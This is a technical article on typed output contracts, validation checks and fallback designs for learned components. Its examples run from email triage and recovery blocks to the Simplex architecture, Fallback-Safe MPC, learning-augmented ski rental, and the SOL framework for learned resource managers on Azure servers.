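# Typed output contracts and fallbacks for learned components in AI agent systems

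## What an output contract promises and what a fallback adds

An agent system is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, with a learned component making at least one of the decisions. A component is a replaceable part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a trained classifier, a call to a large language model or a tool that searches the web. The rest of the program is ordinary code that depends on what the components return. Unlike a sorting routine, which always returns the same list for the same input, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and text hidden in its input can change the answer. Engineers therefore have to decide what the program will accept from a component and what it does when the component returns something else or nothing.

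Suppose a support desk uses a language model to label each incoming email low, normal or urgent. A program then leaves low messages for the end of the week, leaves normal ones for the same day, and telephones the engineer on duty about urgent ones. The three labels are the value set, the finite list of outputs that the program can handle. The output contract states the conditions a reply must meet before the rest of the program may use it. In this case, the reply must be one of the three labels and arrive within two seconds. "Urgent!!", a paragraph explaining why the message seems important, and no reply within two seconds are all violations. The fallback is what the program uses after a violation. For now, assume it is the fixed label "normal".

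The two-second limit also needs isolation, which keeps one component's crash, delay or bad state from spreading to others. If the model call blocks the thread that enforces the limit, a call that hangs also stops the timeout from triggering, and the fallback never runs.

### The wrapper and its guarantee

Contract and fallback together form a wrapper around the component. Write f for the component, x for its input, T for the type (here the value set), P for any further condition that the reply must satisfy, and d for the fallback:

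```
y    = f(x)
w(x) = y       if y arrives in time, y is in T, and P(x, y) holds
w(x) = d(x)    otherwise
```

The program calls f once and keeps the reply, because a second call might return a different answer from the one that passed the check. T fixes the form of the output. P states rules that a list of values cannot express, such as that a message from the fire-alarm system never gets the label "low".

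The rest of the program now calls w and never calls f directly. If w returns y, the check has already established that y meets the contract. If w returns d(x), that value has not been checked, so its validity depends entirely on d. For w to always return a valid output, d must return on every input where f can fail, within the time left, and its value must lie in T and satisfy P. The check must also finish and give the correct result.

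These conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose the support desk tightens P so that fire-alarm messages must be urgent. The constant "normal", which used to satisfy the contract, now violates it on those messages, and the wrapper returns it anyway. The fallback has to become a small rule that returns "urgent" if the alarm system sent the message and "normal" otherwise. Or suppose d calls a second language model. Then d has the same weaknesses as f and needs its own wrapper. A chain of such fallbacks guarantees something only if it ends in a constant or a few lines of code that someone can verify.

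*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) presents a well-known precursor of this construction, the recovery block, as a way for systems to survive design mistakes as well as hardware failures. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983) worked the scheme out for NASA. A recovery block has a primary routine, an acceptance test and one or more alternates. If the primary crashes, overruns its time limit or fails the test, the system restores the variables to their earlier values and runs the first alternate, which must pass the same test. If the last alternate fails, the whole block fails and recovery starts again in the enclosing block. The wrapper above is simpler because it accepts d(x) untested, so whoever writes d must ensure in advance that its output meets the contract.

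### Valid and correct

An output is valid if it meets the contract, and correct if it is also the right answer, which the contract may be unable to test. Suppose the email classifier gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 are correct, 80 are valid but wrong (an outage report labelled "low", for example), and 20 are outside the value set. Validation against the contract rejects only the 20. If the fallback replaces each of those with the default "normal", and that is the right label for 12 of them, all 1,000 outputs are now valid, but 912 are correct and 88 are wrong.

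| Of 1,000 messages | Model alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 980 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 900 | 912 |
| Valid but wrong | 80 | 88 |
| Outside the value set | 20 | 0 |

Every output is now valid, but 88 are wrong. Before the wrapper was added, 80 outputs were valid but wrong. The wrapper added eight more by replacing visible failures with wrong labels that look normal. Even a fallback that was always right would have raised the number of correct labels only to 920, because d has no effect on the original 80 errors. Reducing those requires a better model or a stronger P.

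Melliar-Smith's probability analysis of recovery blocks supports the same conclusion. If the code produces an error with a small probability p and the test misses an error with probability g, a block with no further blocks inside it returns a wrong result with probability of about p × g. Once there are two alternates, adding more does not change this approximation. In the email example, p is 0.1 and g is 0.8, which accounts for 80 wrong results in 1,000. The other eight come from the untested default. Spending on the check therefore prevents more wrong results than spending on a third or fourth fallback.

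Designers can choose how strict to make the check. Melliar-Smith asked only that the test establish that the output is acceptable to the surrounding program, which can let errors through. In one of his examples, the test on a sorting routine confirms that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. A faulty routine that was given 2, 3 and 4 and returned 3, 3 and 3 would pass. Comparing the output with the original items would catch this error but take more computation. He doubted that acceptability tests would catch enough errors for flight control. When the output is free text, such as a drafted reply to a customer, there is no fixed set of allowed values, so the check has to assess meaning. Another model usually does this, and it can also make mistakes.

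His analysis assumed that the alternates fail independently of one another and of the test, which he called unrealistic for some faults. If the primary, the alternates and the test all share a misunderstanding of the task, the block gives no protection against it. The same concern applies to language models, since the most convenient second component is often the same model with another prompt. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of one model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this tendency to fail together. Those agents worked in sequence, so the figure does not carry over directly to a standby that takes over after a failure, but it suggests that a fallback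 may often fail along with the component it replaces if both use the same model.

### Design by contract, and a supplier that promises nothing

The language of contracts comes from the study of ordinary programs. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. Many later writers put the braces around the assertions instead. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, producing a quotient q and a remainder r. Here R is the assertion that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y.

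Hoare noted two limitations that also apply to the wrapper. First, his notation describes a program's result only if the program terminates. With y = 0 the subtraction never ends, so the statement remains true even though the program never produces a result. The wrapper therefore needs "d returns in time" as a separate condition. Second, he described the property he proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Similarly, the wrapper's output can be valid without being correct.

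In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) turned such assertions into a working method, which he built into the programming language Eiffel. The calling code is the client, and the routine it calls is the supplier. In his example, a client gives a Paris courier a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The precondition is what the client must do, and the postcondition is what the supplier must do once the client has met the precondition. A class invariant is a consistency rule that holds for every object of a class whenever other code can observe it. In the email program, one might require each message to be in exactly one queue. If a precondition is broken, the bug is in the client; if a postcondition is broken, the bug is in the supplier.

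Because contracts make responsibility clear, Meyer argued against "defensive programming", the habit of adding checks everywhere in case they help. If the supplier has promised something, the client need not test for it again. By default, Eiffel checked only preconditions, so developers who trusted a library could leave its results unchecked and look for mistakes in the newer code that called it.

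A learned supplier can break this arrangement. The program can meet every precondition, sending the model a complete email in a language it handles well, and still get back a paragraph instead of a label. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a study of 40 open-source agents, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the postcondition of a model call "never holds by construction"; it holds only where the program checks it. Postcondition checks, which Eiffel left off by default, therefore have to stay on in production.

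The meaning of a violation also changes. Meyer always treated a violated assertion as evidence of a bug to be found and fixed, and held that a foreseeable special case belonged in an ordinary "if" statement. An occasional "Urgent!!" from a language model is foreseeable, and no line of code contains the mistake, so by Meyer's division it belongs in the "if", which is where the wrapper puts it. The contract in his sense then applies to w as a whole. If the check and d are both sound, a programmer can establish w's postcondition by reading the code, and callers can rely on it without testing again.

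### Responses to a violation

Meyer allowed a routine three responses when its strategy failed: restore a consistent state and try again, restore a consistent state and report failure to the caller ("organized panic"), or, rarely, recognise a false alarm and continue. Programs built around learned components use a somewhat wider set of responses: reject, retry, repair, substitute or escalate.

Rejecting an output means discarding it and reporting an error. This doesn't lose or hide anything, but the caller needs an alternative.

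A retry calls the component again. Meyer's example gives a user five attempts to type a whole number and then fails. In the email case, if violations occurred at random in 2% of calls, a second attempt would leave 0.4 violations per 1,000 messages. They probably do not occur at random, since whatever in the message provoked the strange reply is still there the second time. Adding the reason for the rejection to the new request at least changes the strategy. Retrying until an output passes also selects for outputs that pass, which may still be wrong. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the chance of wrongly accepting bad work compounds over repeated attempts against the same imperfect check.

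Repair changes the output until it fits the contract. Lowercasing "Urgent!!" and removing its punctuation is safe enough. Searching the reply for one of the three labels can reverse its meaning, because "not urgent" contains "urgent". The repaired value has to go through the contract again, but "urgent" would pass even though it is the wrong label.

In the formula, d(x) represents substitution. Some of Melliar-Smith's alternates give progressively poorer results, each with a warning. For example, a routine that should add an item to a list ends, if every other alternate fails, with an empty list and a warning that both the list and the item are lost. The warning is essential. Meyer found a square-root routine in a programming textbook that, given a negative number, printed a message but returned to its caller as if it had succeeded. A wrapper that substitutes "normal" without recording the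 substitution has the same defect, because its owner will see 1,000 valid labels and no sign that anything failed.

Escalation passes the case to a person. People seldom answer in two seconds, so the designer still has to choose a value d for the program to use in the meantime.

All of these responses rely on the check itself being sound. A failed check can mean a bad output or a broken checker, and the evidence, such as a file that will not parse, may be identical in both cases. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues assign the fault according to who owns the file. If the worker was allowed to write it, the worker's output is at fault and a retry makes sense, but if the damaged file belongs to the checker, the checker needs repair. They also describe checks that pass when they should not. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list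 of known sources, so it never examined a fabricated case from an unknown source. Other checks compared an output with a value that the component under test had supplied.

### Fail closed and fail open

After a violation or a failed check, a system that fails closed withholds the action, and one that fails open lets it proceed. One function can do both. Weng and colleagues describe a gate in STORM, an open-source research agent, that prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. If the call raises an exception, however, the same function rejects the topic. The gate therefore fails closed when the model is unreachable and open when the model's reply is unexpected, and the second is the more serious fault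 in a safety gate.

The usual advice for decisions about access is to fail closed, because someone who is wrongly refused will complain, while a wrongful approval may go unnoticed for months. This advice does not apply to every action. In the email example, the action is a phone call to the engineer. If the default is "normal", the system fails closed and makes no call, so a report of an outage waits in the daily queue. If the default is "urgent", the system fails open, and when the model's provider goes down overnight, it calls the engineer about every newsletter.

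The choice of default depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as on how many labels are correct. Suppose that of the 20 violations, 12 were really normal, six low and two urgent. Defaulting to "normal" gets 12 of them right and defaulting to "urgent" gets two, for totals of 912 and 902 correct labels. But if one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless calls to the engineer, the two emergencies missed by "normal" are as bad as 100 needless calls, while "urgent" causes only 18. "Urgent" is then a much better default despite being less accurate, provided the engineer keeps answering calls.

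Some systems cannot safely do nothing. An aircraft in flight, for example, needs a command to its control surfaces at every moment. For such systems, Melliar-Smith passed on a suggestion from NASA staff to keep the first, simple version of the flight program, validated at great expense, as a permanent alternate, together with its equally well-validated test. Newer versions with a smoother ride or better fuel economy would run as the primary.

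## Robot controllers that can hand over to a safe controller

The support desk could use a constant as its fallback because the label "normal" is always available. In a moving machine, a command that is safe now can be dangerous a second later. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of v m/s, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. If an obstacle is 30 m ahead, a vehicle braking from 10 m/s stops with 20 m to spare, but one braking from 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, both stopping distances double.

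A fallback for such a machine therefore has to be able to keep it within its limits, starting from its current state. Since that state keeps changing, the program has to keep this condition true while everything is still working.

### The Simplex architecture

Melliar-Smith's suggestion of keeping an old, simple flight program in reserve resembles the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted operators to be able to upgrade control software while it was running, even if the new modules contained errors. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control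 system upgrades*, applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, which is used in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a high-assurance controller, which is simple enough to verify but performs less well. Switching logic decides which controller's command reaches the machine. Before deployment, engineers define the set S of safe states, such as those without a collision. They then work out a smaller set R of recoverable states, from which the high-assurance controller can keep the machine in S despite any disturbance within stated limits. For the vehicle on a dry road, R contains every combination of speed v and distance in which the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away.

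At each control step, the logic does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the command that the high-performance controller proposes.
2. It works out every state that the machine could be in at the next step if it carried out that command.
3. If all of those states are in R, it lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, it hands control to the trusted controller, which can still recover because the current state is in R.

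A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves S, provided the model of its motion is right. The argument does not depend on how the high-performance controller chose its command, so that controller can be a neural network.

The second step makes the handover happen early, before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop, and is 41 m from the obstacle, and the logic runs every 0.1 seconds. Braking now would leave 1 m to spare. If the high-performance controller proposes holding the speed, the logic has to reject the proposal and brake now, because the vehicle would otherwise cover 2 m before the next decision and be 39 m away, too close to stop.

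Unlike the acceptance test in a recovery block, this check must happen before the command is carried out, because a vehicle cannot return to where it was a second ago the way a recovery block can restore its variables. The command doesn't have to be correct. Even a pointless detour is acceptable if the trusted controller can recover from wherever it leads. In the wrapper's notation, P(x, y) now means that the fallback will still be feasible after the machine carries out y.

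The guarantee depends on the model used to calculate R. If the engineers assumed a dry road, the logic will brake too late on a wet one. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) deals with physical failures that change how a system behaves. It adds a monitor that estimates the resulting uncertainty and can trigger the switch, and it uses a trusted controller designed to tolerate such changes. The guarantee also requires verifying the trusted controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace this verification, so controllers that are hard to verify can serve as the backup.

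### Fallback-Safe MPC

Simplex logic needs an estimate of the machine's state. If that estimate comes from a neural network processing camera images, and the network fails, the logic will check the wrong state. A trusted controller that uses the same estimate will go wrong too. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller for this situation in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again.

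The controller receives three inputs at each step: the perception network's estimate of the full state, a fallback measurement, and an anomaly score. The fallback measurement, such as speed from a wheel sensor, is assumed to stay accurate when the network fails. The anomaly score is higher when the camera images look unlike the training data. The designer also chooses a bound on the perception error. Estimates within the bound count as reliable, and any larger error is a perception fault. A loose bound makes normal operation more cautious because the planner must allow for larger errors, while a tight one triggers the fallback more often.

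After a fault, the machine needs somewhere to go where it can remain safe without the network. Sinha and colleagues call this a recovery set. Write f for the machine's motion, g(x) for the fallback measurement in state x, w for a disturbance and π for a recovery policy that sees only g(x). A set of safe states X_R is a recovery set if

```
f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in X_R    for every x in X_R and every allowed w
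```

Once the machine is in the set, the policy keeps it there despite any disturbance. For example, a drone that has landed and switched off its motors no longer needs to detect obstacles.

To ensure that it can still reach the recovery set, the controller computes two plans at every step. The normal plan is for carrying out the task and uses the full estimate. The fallback plan uses only the fallback measurement. For every disturbance and every perception error within the bound, the fallback plan must respect all safety limits and end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Both plans must begin with the same command.

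This shared first command makes the handover work. Suppose the network fails at step 8. The controller can't compute a new fallback plan because its estimate is no longer reliable. But the command it carried out at step 7 was also the start of an existing fallback plan, so it continues with the rest of that plan. When the plan ends, the recovery policy takes over. The normal plan may have to change to allow this, for instance by having the drone slow down before a stretch where it cannot land. Sinha and colleagues proved that if a valid pair of plans exists at the start, and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first fault, the machine stays within its limits.

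The monitor therefore must not miss the first fault. To set its threshold, they record trial runs in which the true state is known and collect the anomaly scores at the first fault in each run. If the designer accepts a 10% chance of missing a fault, the monitor uses a threshold that roughly 90% of these scores would reach. With n recorded faults and a chosen miss rate δ, the probability of a miss is at most

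```
δ + 1/(n + 1) + D
```

where D measures how much the conditions at the first fault differ between the trial runs and actual use. With 99 recorded faults, the middle term adds one percentage point. With nine, it adds ten points, which would use up a 10% risk limit by itself. D is zero if the environments come from the same distribution and the trial runs used the same controller with a perfect monitor. Otherwise, there is generally no tight limit on D, so a threshold set in rain gives no firm assurance in fog.

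Sinha and colleagues first tested the planning on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone's vision failed during a landing. Fallback-Safe MPC abandoned the landing and flew up into open space, while a controller that assumed reliable vision crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a feasible route to a landing spot on the far side. A comparison controller looked for an escape route only after the fault occurred, and had to land on the road.

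The third experiment tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line from camera images. The team trained it on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and then ran it in rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more.

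The rate of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a risk tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would have left the runway had it continued, and in the rest the stop was unnecessary. These were good results from few calibration runs, but the test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, so D was zero. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after a fault, so an aircraft that stops in a passing shower remains stopped after the shower ends.

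### The cost of falling back

A fallback that triggers too often can keep a machine safe by preventing it from doing anything. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, which had a safety shield between learned controllers and simulated robot arms, by sending deliberately unsafe commands during 50 episodes on each of six tasks. On the five single-arm tasks, the shield removed 98% to 100% of the violations, but the system completed none of the tasks. The configured forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace, and whenever an arm came near it, the shield replaced the entire command with zeros, which happened on 75% to 100% of steps.

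The success rates are weak evidence of how much the shield would hurt a good controller's performance, because only one task was ever completed without the shield, in one of 50 episodes (2%). The share of discarded commands is better evidence of the problem. The original evaluation counted violations and blocked actions but not completed tasks, so it could not have shown that the robot had stopped working. Qin and colleagues suggest checking in advance that the shield allows a trajectory known to be good.

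Counting completed tasks would reveal such a shield, but it would not limit the loss from trusting a bad prediction or ignoring a good one. For some decisions, that loss has a proven limit. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a possibly wrong prediction and still guarantee a limit on how badly they do relative to the best choice in hindsight. Its running example is the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, without knowing how many days the season will last. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller.

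Zhao and colleagues give a rule from Purohit and colleagues that uses a learned forecast and a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. With a purchase price of B, the skier buys at the start of day λB if the forecast is at least B days of skiing, and at the start of day B/λ otherwise, rounding up where necessary. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys at the start of day 5 if the forecast is at least 10 days, and at the start of day 20 if it is shorter.

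| Days skied | Lowest cost in hindsight | Cost after a long forecast (ratio) | Cost after a short forecast (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| 5 | 5 | 14 (2.8) | 5 (1.0) |
| 10 | 10 | 14 (1.4) | 10 (1.0) |
| 20 | 10 | 14 (1.4) | 29 (2.9) |

After a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for four days and then buys, for a total of 14. The worst case is a season that ends on day 5, just after the purchase, when renting throughout would have cost 5. After a forecast of a short season, the worst case is a season of 20 days or more, in which the skier pays 19 in rent and 10 for the skis, when buying on the first day would have cost 10. The ratio of the skier's cost to the lowest possible cost is therefore at most 2.9, however bad the forecast. If the forecast is correct, the ratio is at most 1.4, because a long season costs 14 instead of 10 and a short season costs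 the minimum.

The general limits, which ignore rounding, are slightly higher. After a long forecast, the skier pays at most λB in rent and B for the skis. If the season is long, the lowest possible cost is B, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ, or 1.5. If the season ends right after the purchase, the lowest possible cost is about λB, so the ratio is at most (λB + B)/λB = 1 + 1/λ, or 3. After a short forecast, the worst-case ratio is (B/λ + B)/B, which is also 1 + 1/λ. The best fixed rule without a forecast guarantees a ratio of 2, so a skier who uses the forecast accepts a higher worst-case ratio in return for a lower cost when the forecast is right.

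A monitor combined with a safe baseline does not automatically have such a limit. Suppose the skier buys on day 1 if the forecast is for a long season and never buys if it is for a short one, unless a monitor detects a bad forecast and switches to a cautious rule. If the forecast is long and the season ends after one day, the skier has paid 10 instead of 1 before the monitor can detect the error. If the forecast is short and the monitor reacts only after 60 days, the skier has paid 60 in rent and then buys for 10, seven times the lowest cost. The rule with λ = 0.5 avoids both outcomes because the skier never buys before day 5 and never rents beyond day 19.

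Zhao and colleagues point out that monitoring performance or running a baseline does not give a safeguard a proven limit. A safeguard can act only while the information it needs is available and the action is still reversible. Switching may itself add substantial overhead. In a computer's cache, for example, a learned policy may have kept different data from what the baseline would have kept, and correcting this takes time. SOL, a framework for learned resource managers on cloud servers, uses operational safeguards of this kind.

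### Language model agents without a defined safe state

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue for applying runtime control from robotics to language models and similar systems. They note that a conversation can become harmful even when each reply seems acceptable, so checking each reply separately may miss the problem. In their Grounded Observer framework, one model proposes a response and an observer model checks it against written constraints in light of the interaction so far. The system can then block the response, request another or redirect the conversation. They applied the framework to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

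Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the framework gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it cannot determine the state of an interaction with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. Simplex can give one because engineers verify its trusted controller and calculate which states are recoverable. An observer that judges a conversation has no such verified controller or calculation to rely on.

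A proved limit can still hold with a language model in narrower cases. The ski-rental limit of 3 holds for any forecast, including one from a language model, provided the program can turn every reply into a number. The limit of 1.5 holds only if the forecast is correct. Zhao and colleagues found no result that extends such guarantees to free text in general. They also warn against using a model's own confidence to decide how far to trust it, since the probability it assigns to text may not match the probability that the text is right.

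A more basic objection to using this pattern for language model agents is that they seldom have a defined safe state. A drone can land, but a conversation often has no clear equivalent. Silence may harm a user in distress, and a standard message may be no better. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a system in a clinic waiting room whose generic calming advice makes a patient more anxious. There is also no equation that predicts how the patient will respond, so nobody can calculate which conversations are recoverable.

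The objection is weaker when an agent works through tools whose effects are known. Suppose an agent changing a customer's flight cancels the old ticket first and then fails. Stopping leaves the customer without a flight. If the agent buys a refundable new ticket first, it can stop at any point and the customer will still have a seat. The recovery set is then every state in which the customer holds at least one valid ticket and can get a refund on any extra one. The recovery policy is to make no more bookings and alert staff, using the airline's records instead of the model's account of what it did. But if the refund is available for only 24 hours, the system will leave the recovery set unless someone responds within that time.

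## Learned resource managers on cloud servers and in operating systems

A program that manages a cloud server usually has a defined safe state, which a conversation lacks. It can restore a processor's normal clock speed after raising it, or return a customer's idle processor cores after lending them to someone else. Knowing when to do so is harder, because the program may make many decisions a second and its latest prediction may already be out of date.

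In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 management programs that run alongside customers' work on Microsoft's Azure servers. They call these programs agents, meaning small control programs, not language models. Each has one narrow job, such as checking disk space or limiting power use, and in 2022 all of them followed fixed rules or the results of earlier analysis. Wang and colleagues estimated that 27 of the agents (35%) could do better by learning from the server they run on.

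This learning has to happen on the server. If an agent needs to know how many cores a customer will use in the next 25 milliseconds, an answer from a central service would arrive too late. But engineers cannot vet the model in advance, because it learns from a workload that nobody has tested it on. The agents also run at lower priority than customers' programs, and a busy server may leave them without processor time for an unpredictable period. Wang and colleagues built SOL, short for Safe On-node Learning, to keep learned agents from harming customers under these conditions.

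### The Model loop and the Actuator loop

SOL divides each agent into a Model, which learns and predicts, and an Actuator, which changes settings on the server. Each runs its own loop in its own thread, and a queue carries predictions from the Model to the Actuator. Training a model takes far more computing than setting a clock speed, so on a busy server the Model may fall behind while the Actuator still gets enough time to act. The support desk needed the same separation to meet its two-second limit.

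The Model loop works in rounds called epochs:

1. It collects measurements and passes each one to a validation function. Only measurements that pass reach the model.
2. Once it has enough valid measurements, it updates the model and asks for a prediction. If the epoch's time limit runs out first, it sends a default prediction instead.
3. Every few epochs, it runs an assessment function that tests whether the model is accurate enough. While this test fails, SOL intercepts the model's predictions and sends default predictions in their place.

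The model continues to learn and predict during interception, so it can pass a later assessment and regain control without anyone restarting it.

A prediction is a typed object that holds a value and an expiry time. The email label had no expiry time because an urgent message is still urgent a minute later. A forecast for the next 25 milliseconds can satisfy its contract when it arrives but no longer satisfy it by the time the program uses it, so the Actuator has to consider the prediction's age when using it. Default predictions also expire because they too depend on recent measurements.

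The Actuator has one main function, which SOL calls when a prediction arrives or when a maximum waiting time has passed, whichever comes first. Its input has this type:

```
Option<Prediction<P>>
```

P is the type of the predicted value, such as a clock speed. "Option" means that the input contains either a prediction or nothing. The developer who writes the function therefore has to decide what the agent should do without a prediction. SOL cannot check whether that decision is good, but a missing prediction is hard to overlook because the interface includes that case from the start.

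Two further safeguards do not depend on the predictions. The Actuator has an end-to-end check that measures the agent's effect on the server or on customers, whatever the state of the model. If the check fails, SOL calls a mitigation function and stops the Actuator loop until the measurements improve. Developers must also write a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores the server's normal settings. It uses nothing from the agent's memory, and calling it again has no further effect, so an operator who knows nothing about the agent can run it at any time, even if the agent has crashed.

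The clean-up function is useful because the two loops are only partly isolated. They run in separate threads of one process, which protects the Actuator from a slow Model but not from a memory fault that kills the whole process. If the process dies while the processor is running fast, the processor will stay fast until an operator or a separate watchdog runs the clean-up function.

### SmartOverclock through four failures

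SmartOverclock, one of three agents that Wang and colleagues built with SOL, sets the processor speed for each virtual machine (the simulated computer that a customer rents). A higher speed helps a program that is calculating but wastes power on one that is waiting for a disk. The agent cannot see inside the virtual machine, so it uses the number of instructions completed per second as a sign of progress. Once a second, it chooses 1.5 GHz (the normal speed), 1.9 GHz or 2.3 GHz. It learns by trial and error, following its current policy 90% of the time and picking a speed at random otherwise.

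The validation function discards any instruction count that is below zero or above the processor's maximum, which is the highest clock speed multiplied by the largest number of instructions per cycle. If the processor could complete at most four instructions per cycle, the limit at 2.3 GHz would be 9.2 billion instructions per second. The function would then discard a faulty counter's reading of 40 billion, but it would still pass a false reading of 5 billion to the model.

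Suppose the counters work but the model has learned to choose 2.3 GHz for a program that is waiting for its disk. Checking outputs individually would never catch this mistake, because 2.3 GHz is in the value set and every output is therefore valid. Over ten epochs, the assessment function compares the reward observed while overclocking (a score based on the instruction rate and clock speed) with the reward expected at 1.5 GHz. If the average difference falls below a threshold, SOL replaces the policy's choices with the default of 1.5 GHz. The random choices continue, which uses some extra power but gives the model new evidence to learn from.

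SmartOverclock can assess its model because it can measure within seconds of each decision whether the higher speed helped, whereas the support desk may not discover for days that it labelled an outage "low". The assessment therefore tests whether the model's recent outputs were correct, at least according to the reward, as well as valid.

When a prediction is late, no assessment is needed. The Actuator waits up to five seconds (five epochs) and then sets the speed to 1.5 GHz. Wang and colleagues accepted a five-second wait because the only harm from a stale choice is some wasted power.

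The fourth failure is a workload that has nothing to gain from a higher speed, for example because it has gone idle. For this case, the end-to-end check calculates the share of processor cycles that did useful work:

```
α = (cycles running − cycles stalled) / all cycles
```

If the processor runs for 900 of every 1,000 cycles but is stalled for 800 of them, α is 0.1. The check takes the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds and restores 1.5 GHz if that value is below a threshold. If the agent records α once a second, roughly 90 of the last 100 values must be low before the check restores 1.5 GHz, but about ten high values are enough to lift the restriction. The check therefore favours customers' performance over power savings. While the restriction is active, it also stops the agent's random choices, which would otherwise keep wasting power during a long idle period.

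### Different defaults for cores and memory

SmartHarvest and SmartMemory use the same framework with very different defaults. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle cores to another virtual machine and must return them before the customer needs them. SmartMemory decides which data to keep in fast, expensive memory and which to move to a slower tier.

| | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
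|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an epoch | 1 second | 25 milliseconds | 38.4 seconds |
| Default while the model fails its assessment | 1.5 GHz | Lend fewer cores | Offer only the coldest 5% of regions for slow memory |
| Response if no prediction arrives | 1.5 GHz after 5 seconds | Return all cores after 100 milliseconds | Leave the data where it is |
| Sign of harm in the end-to-end check | Little useful processor activity | Customers' programs wait too long for a core | More than 20% of accesses go to slow memory |
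| Mitigation | 1.5 GHz | Return all cores | Bring back the 100 most-used regions |

SmartHarvest waits only 100 milliseconds because a stale decision slows a customer's program. SmartMemory can leave its last decision in force for longer, since moving data back takes time and space and most of the data is probably still in the right place. Its clean-up function moves data back to fast memory until everything has returned or the fast memory is full, so it may not fully restore the original state.

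SmartMemory also has the most elaborate default. To save work, the model normally scans frequently used regions every 0.3 seconds and quiet ones as rarely as every 9.6 seconds. The busiest regions can therefore get 32 times as many scans, so raw counts would make them look busier than they are. The default reduces all the scans to the lowest rate before ranking the regions, then keeps all but the coldest 5% in fast memory. It is a small algorithm with its own inputs, so it needs more care than a constant such as 1.5 GHz.

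The agents also differ in what they treat as bad data. If a customer with eight cores uses all eight, the reading doesn't show whether the customer would have used more. The reading is accurate, but training on it would make the model underestimate demand. SmartHarvest therefore discards all measurements taken while the customer's cores are all in use, which no range check would do.

### The failure experiments

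Wang and colleagues tested the agents on one two-socket Intel server with 52 cores, using benchmark programs in place of customers' workloads. They deliberately caused each failure and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard.

| Failure | Effect | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock gets 5% impossible readings | Lost performance | 17% | None |
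| SmartOverclock's model always picks the top speed | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
| SmartOverclock's prediction is 30 seconds late | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
| SmartHarvest trains on fully used cores | Longer response time | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |
| SmartMemory's workload keeps changing | Time on target | 66% | 90% |

The power figures in the second row come from a disk-bound program, the worst case for an agent stuck at the top speed. The agent with the broken model used 3.68 times as much power as one with a correct model, which would have stayed mostly at 1.5 GHz. With model assessment, it used 1.18 times as much. The continuing random choices and the time needed to notice the fault may account for some of the remaining 18%. When Wang and colleagues broke the model in the same way on a storage server under heavy load, the agent still performed well, because the server program always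 benefits from a higher speed.

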